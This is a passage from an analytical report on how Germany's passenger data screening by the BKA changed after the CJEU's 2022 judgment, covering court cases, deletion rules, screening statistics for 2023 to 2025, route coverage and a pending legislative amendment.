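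The Wiesbaden Administrative Court reportedly ruled in December 2022 that the screening had lacked a legal basis. The exact date, file numbers and reasoning are unconfirmed, and it is unclear what the claimants obtained or whether the BKA appealed. Neither eucrim's entry for De Capitani's case nor *Case C-215/20*, its entry for the other Wiesbaden claimant, gives an outcome. The *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023) of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) lists the organisation's successes up to 20 December, including a hearing on police data analysis, but no passenger data ruling. The report of a ruling could still be correct, since GFF may have left out a decision that was not yet final, but the omission is surprising if the organisation had just won.

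Such a ruling would be easy to explain in De Capitani's case because the German Act covered his intra-EU flights permanently, without the time-limited decision that the CJEU now required. Even if Germany could have justified screening that route, the BKA should have deleted his data after six months, around May 2020, not in late 2024.

The other Wiesbaden claimant, JV, had a weaker case against the screening itself. JV flew to and from South America, and the judgment allows states to screen all passengers on such routes. JV could still demand deletion, because the six months had ended by about November 2019 and the BKA would have needed objective evidence of a risk to keep the records after that. The Wiesbaden judges would have needed a further reason to find that the screening of these flights also lacked a legal basis, for example that the Act did not contain the clear rules on human review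 that the CJEU required.

The outcome of the three Cologne suits against Lufthansa is also unclear. The CJEU normally sends a judgment to other national courts that have asked similar questions and asks whether they still need an answer, so the Cologne judges may have withdrawn their references. The woman who had booked flights between Munich and Ankara would have had few arguments left anyway, because airlines may still send the records of every passenger on a flight to or from Turkey. At most, she could have objected to the transfer of details that the CJEU had excluded, such as entries in the free text field or contact details of third parties (para. 131).

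## What changed in German practice, according to government figures

When the CJEU gave its judgment, the German Act still required the BKA to screen every intra-EU flight and keep everyone's data for five years. Only parliament can amend an Act, but the BKA had to follow the judgment before parliament did so. *Das Urteil des Europäischen Gerichtshofs vom 21. Juni 2022* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022), by parliament's research service, explains that member states owe the EU loyal cooperation under its treaties, and that this duty binds police authorities as well as courts. The BKA therefore had to read the Act in line with the CJEU's interpretation and not apply any provision whose wording made that impossible.

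A narrower reading was enough for some provisions, such as the list of data airlines send. But the paper advised the BKA to stop applying a clause that let the police use passenger records for other purposes. The term "serious crime" was harder to deal with because German law has no such category. Ordinary fraud carries up to five years in prison, which is above the Directive's threshold, but courts can also punish it with just a fine. The paper suggested borrowing an existing list of offences from the code of criminal procedure, or counting only offences that the criminal code classes as felonies. It is unclear whether the BKA adopted either idea.

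### The changes of 2023

On 30 June 2022, nine days after the judgment, the system held 575 million records. Two months later the Bundesregierung told parliament that it was still analysing the ruling and expected it to restrict the screening. Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, an answer to parliament from June 2024, dates the changes that followed:

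- On 30 January 2023, new rules for retrospective searches took effect.
- On 1 February, the passenger data unit began to require a link between the offence and air travel.
- On 14 February, it stopped processing intra-EU flights unless an official assessment supported doing so.
- On 26 April, it began marking each new record for automatic deletion after six months.
- On 26 October, it finished erasing all records from before 26 April.
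- On 14 December, it became able to keep records with a confirmed database hit for up to five years.

The unit also trained its staff to meet the stricter standard for checking matches.

The first change took seven months and automatic deletion took ten, which was slow given that the CJEU had ruled out a transitional period. But erasing the old data gave the Wiesbaden claimants much of what they had sued for. De Capitani's records from November 2019 must have been deleted by 26 October 2023, about a year before the five-year rule would have required their deletion.

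### More passengers, hardly more arrests

The figures for the next two years are in the German government's answer of October 2025 and its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, published in June 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 125.7 million | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Database matches | 377,363 hits | 207,409 cases | 242,427 cases |
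| Pattern matches | 6,415 hits | 6,831 cases | 4,615 cases |
| Confirmed cases | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Confirmed cases from document searches | 53,773 | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Measures against wanted persons | 9,800 | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

The apparent fall in database matches between 2023 and 2024 comes at least partly from a change in counting. Through 2023 the government counted every hit, even when several records for the same passenger each produced one. Since 2024 it has grouped hits on the same passenger and flight into one case. It already counted confirmed matches by case, so those figures are comparable across all three years. The passenger totals include frequent flyers once for each trip, so the number of different people is lower.

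From 2023 to 2025 the number of passengers screened each year rose by 41% (51 million) and the number of arrests by 5% (72). Most of the growth in measures came from open checks, in which officers stop and question or search a wanted person. These rose from 2,800 to 5,408. The arrest figures do not show how many of the people arrested the police would have caught anyway, or how many the courts convicted.

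Staff now confirm a much larger share of the computer's matches than in 2019, when they rejected 99.6% of them. In 2025, confirmed cases equalled about 41% of database cases. The change in counting explains only part of this increase. Another likely reason is that three quarters of confirmed cases now concern documents. A passport number is easier to verify than a name without a date of birth, so the higher rate does not show that the system has become much better at recognising people.

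The government has no figures on what officers did in the 76,204 document cases. The remaining 24,202 cases led to 12,819 measures, which leaves up to 11,383 cases, or 47%, in which officers did not record finding the wanted person. Some of these passengers never boarded, and others may have been the wrong person. The share was similar in 2019, at 44%, but far fewer people were affected then.

Members of the opposition party Die Linke, whose questions produced these answers, understated how productive the system was. In the preface to their 2024 inquiry, they wrote that officers had found 19,827 people of interest in 2022, or 0.005% of all passengers. They had divided by the 424.3 million records rather than the number of passengers. At about 3.5 records per passenger, the share would be closer to 0.016%.

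### Whose data the BKA still keeps

In 2025 the system deleted 585.5 million records after six months and kept 398,886 (fewer than one in a thousand) for longer in masked form.

At 3.5 records per passenger, however, the records the BKA kept would belong to some 110,000 passengers, far more than the 24,202 confirmed cases that did not concern documents. It therefore appears to keep passengers' booking data for years after confirming only that their document was on a wanted list.

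Under the judgment, longer storage requires objective evidence of a risk. A document match could be such evidence if someone is travelling on a stolen passport, but it would be poor evidence if the owner had reported the passport lost, then found it and travelled on it. The government does not say whether staff distinguish between these situations before they keep the data.

The police have continued to use the system since the storage period was shortened. They and other authorities requested 7,120 retrospective searches in 2025, compared with 4,194 in 2021, and the unit found data for 64% of the requests, up from 55%. This weakens the Commission's argument that investigators need five years of everyone's records, but does not refute it, because the system now covers more airlines and the police may have stopped asking about older journeys.

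### Pattern hits without results

The government's answers do not give separate results for pattern hits. The arrests and other measures in the table all concern passengers whom officers identified as the person in a wanted notice, but a pattern hit does not require such a notice. The answers for 2024 and 2025 do not make clear whether the confirmed cases include pattern hits.

The BKA should have the numbers, since its staff check every hit. The problem is partly that members of parliament asked for separate counts of database and pattern hits, but only a combined count of confirmed hits. In 2026 they also asked how long the patterns had been in use, but referred to the wrong question in their own list, and the government declined to answer.

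The patterns flagged about 26 cases per million passengers in 2025, still far fewer than the legislature expected. This low rate limits the harm from bad patterns, but all 4,615 cases could have involved innocent people.

The unit was using 56 patterns on 31 May 2024 and 83 on 13 October 2025. Of the 83, the Federal Police had requested 53, customs 27 and the BKA three. Yet there were about a third fewer pattern cases in 2025 than in 2024. The new patterns may be narrower or match rarer kinds of travel, but the government does not explain the drop.

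The oldest of the 83 patterns had been running since 20 December 2021, and another 16 had been in use for more than a year. In all, 41 had been in use for more than six months, so the unit should have reviewed each of these 41 at least once. A pattern may have stayed in use because it works well, but without its results, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews remove patterns that mostly flag innocent people, as they would have to under the CJEU's requirement to reduce false matches.

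The research service thought the Act's rules on patterns, which also forbid discriminatory features, already satisfied the judgment. The government said in 2022 that no pattern was based only on passenger data. But neither the Act's wording nor the way officials design a pattern shows that the people the pattern flags "might be reasonably suspected" of a serious crime.

### Every route into Germany

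The judgment initially reduced the system's reach. The system covered 86% of air passengers in Germany in June 2022 but only about 72% at the end of 2023, although more airlines had joined. At that time, it covered 177 intra-EU routes into Germany and 354 out of the country.

By August 2025 the share was back up to about 90%. At the end of 2025 the system processed every intra-EU route into Germany and 235 outgoing ones. It processed 631,768 intra-EU flights in 2025, up from 539,642 in 2024.

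The authorities seem to have adjusted the coverage at times. The monthly count rose from about 42,500 flights in May 2024 to more than 61,000 in both June and July, then fell to about 44,000 in August. The increase may be due to the European football championship, which Germany hosted that June and July, though the government does not say so.

The government also does not say what threat justifies covering every incoming route. Its 2024 answer refers to a threat assessment and the next two to a risk assessment, but none describes the assessment's contents. The difference in wording may mean nothing, but the nature of the threat matters legally because only a terrorist threat can justify screening every intra-EU flight. The answers also do not mention the time limit or the independent review that the CJEU requires for such screening.

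Germany could argue that it still selects routes because it leaves out some outgoing ones. That argument would be weak for incoming flights, since Germany includes all of those routes. Germany may have an assessment that meets the stricter test for a terrorist threat. The CJEU did not require states to publish this assessment, so the lack of a published one does not prove a breach.

The known results do little to support the terrorism argument. In the first half of 2022, the last period with a breakdown by offence, 88% of the wanted notices that led to measures fell under the Act's serious crime heading, so at most about 12% could have concerned terrorism.

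It is also impossible to tell what the wider coverage has achieved. The government reported 616 arrests on intra-EU flights for both 2023 and 2024, which could be a coincidence but looks more like a copying error. For 2025 it reported 982 arrests of people entering Germany and said that it kept no separate count for intra-EU flights. That count would best show whether the expansion was worthwhile, and it is missing for the year in which coverage of incoming routes became complete.

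### From 4,247 approved searches to 330

In 2023 German judges approved 2,855 retrospective searches, out of 3,279 requests that met the legal conditions. In 2024 they approved 4,247, the same as the number of admissible requests. For 2025 the government reported only 330 approvals for 6,484 admissible requests.

The government's 2025 figure of 330 judge-approved searches probably covers only searches in the masked data, the small stock that remains after six months, whereas the 2024 figure covers search requests in general. If the 2025 figure covered all searches, the BKA would have been breaking the CJEU's rule on prior approval on a large scale, since that rule also applies to recent data. The question could be read either way, because it asked how often a judge had ordered a search "in the data sets", directly after a question about records that had reached the six-month limit.

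So the scope of the count changed, but the practice may have changed too. The government does not say whether judges still approve searches of newer data. A single figure for all approvals in 2025 would show whether the practice changed.

The unit received 4,805 requests in 2024, and 558 of them were not admissible. It is unclear whether the unit rejected those itself or some failed before a judge, so the identical figures for that year also do not show that judges approved everything the police wanted.

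### An amendment without a date

The government had promised to bring the Act into line with the judgment. In June 2024 ministries were still discussing the change and had no timetable. That summer the interior ministry circulated a draft that would have restricted screening of intra-EU flights. It would also have written the requirement for a judge's approval into the Act, with an exception for imminent danger.

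The detectives' union BDK objected in *Novellierung des Fluggastdatengesetzes* (BDK, 2024) that the draft restricted data processing unnecessarily and would create extra work. It wanted the BKA to decide on searches and a court to check the decision promptly afterwards. It argued that advance approval offers little protection because a judge under time pressure cannot properly verify what the police say. The larger police union GdP (2024) accepted the draft in principle but also wanted the court's review to come later. It warned that criminals could avoid the screening by breaking their journey within the EU.

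The unions' concern about hurried judges is reasonable, but the CJEU allows later review only in justified emergencies, so Germany could not lawfully make it the normal procedure. Giving judges more time and better information would address the problem. The concern about stopovers is also reasonable from a policing perspective, but the CJEU accepted such gaps when it limited screening within the EU.

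The German aviation association feared that collecting and sending the data would become much more complex, according to Lobbyregister's *Gesetz zur Änderung von Vorschriften über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten* (2024), an entry in parliament's register of lobbying. The association also insisted that airlines should not have to guarantee that booking records are complete and correct.

The association still listed the amendment as a project on 13 July 2026, and there is no sign that parliament had passed it by then. The Act therefore still contains a five-year storage period that the BKA no longer applies to most passengers. The rules that protect passengers are largely administrative practice, which the authorities can change without a vote in parliament. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's demand for clear and precise rules, especially on how officials check matches.

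### New rules on identity data

Two EU regulations from December 2024 will add another stream of data, advance passenger information (API), which consists of flight details and the identity data from a traveller's passport or identity card. Regulation 2025/12 covers border checks and replaces an older directive (Generalsekretariat des Rates, *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates über die Erhebung*). Regulation 2025/13 covers terrorism and serious crime (Europäisches Parlament und Rat, *Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates über die Erhebung und Übermittlung*, 2024).

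Airlines will send these data to national authorities through a central EU router. The authorities can then use them to check the booking records, which could reduce cases of mistaken identity because API data include the date of birth that many booking records lack. In June 2026 the EU's IT agency, eu-LISA, was still developing the router, and the German government could not yet estimate the cost or say which laws it would have to change.

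Germany has also planned to reform its Federal Police Act. At present the Federal Police request identity data only for routes they consider risky. According to members of parliament who questioned the government in 2025, the draft would remove that restriction and require airlines to send the Federal Police identity data for all flights from outside the EU, in addition to the booking records they send to the BKA. In June 2026 the government still cited the old provision as the basis for these checks.

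In 2025 the older checks produced 20,161 hits on persons from 26.7 million records, while the much larger booking system led to 12,819 measures. The comparison is rough, because a hit does not always lead to a measure and the Federal Police choose risky routes for the older checks. But it somewhat supports the claimants' argument that the police can find wanted people with a short set of identity data.

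The government is still considering whether to extend passenger screening to other means of transport. The CJEU's limits on screening intra-EU flights would also apply to trains, coaches and ferries between EU countries.
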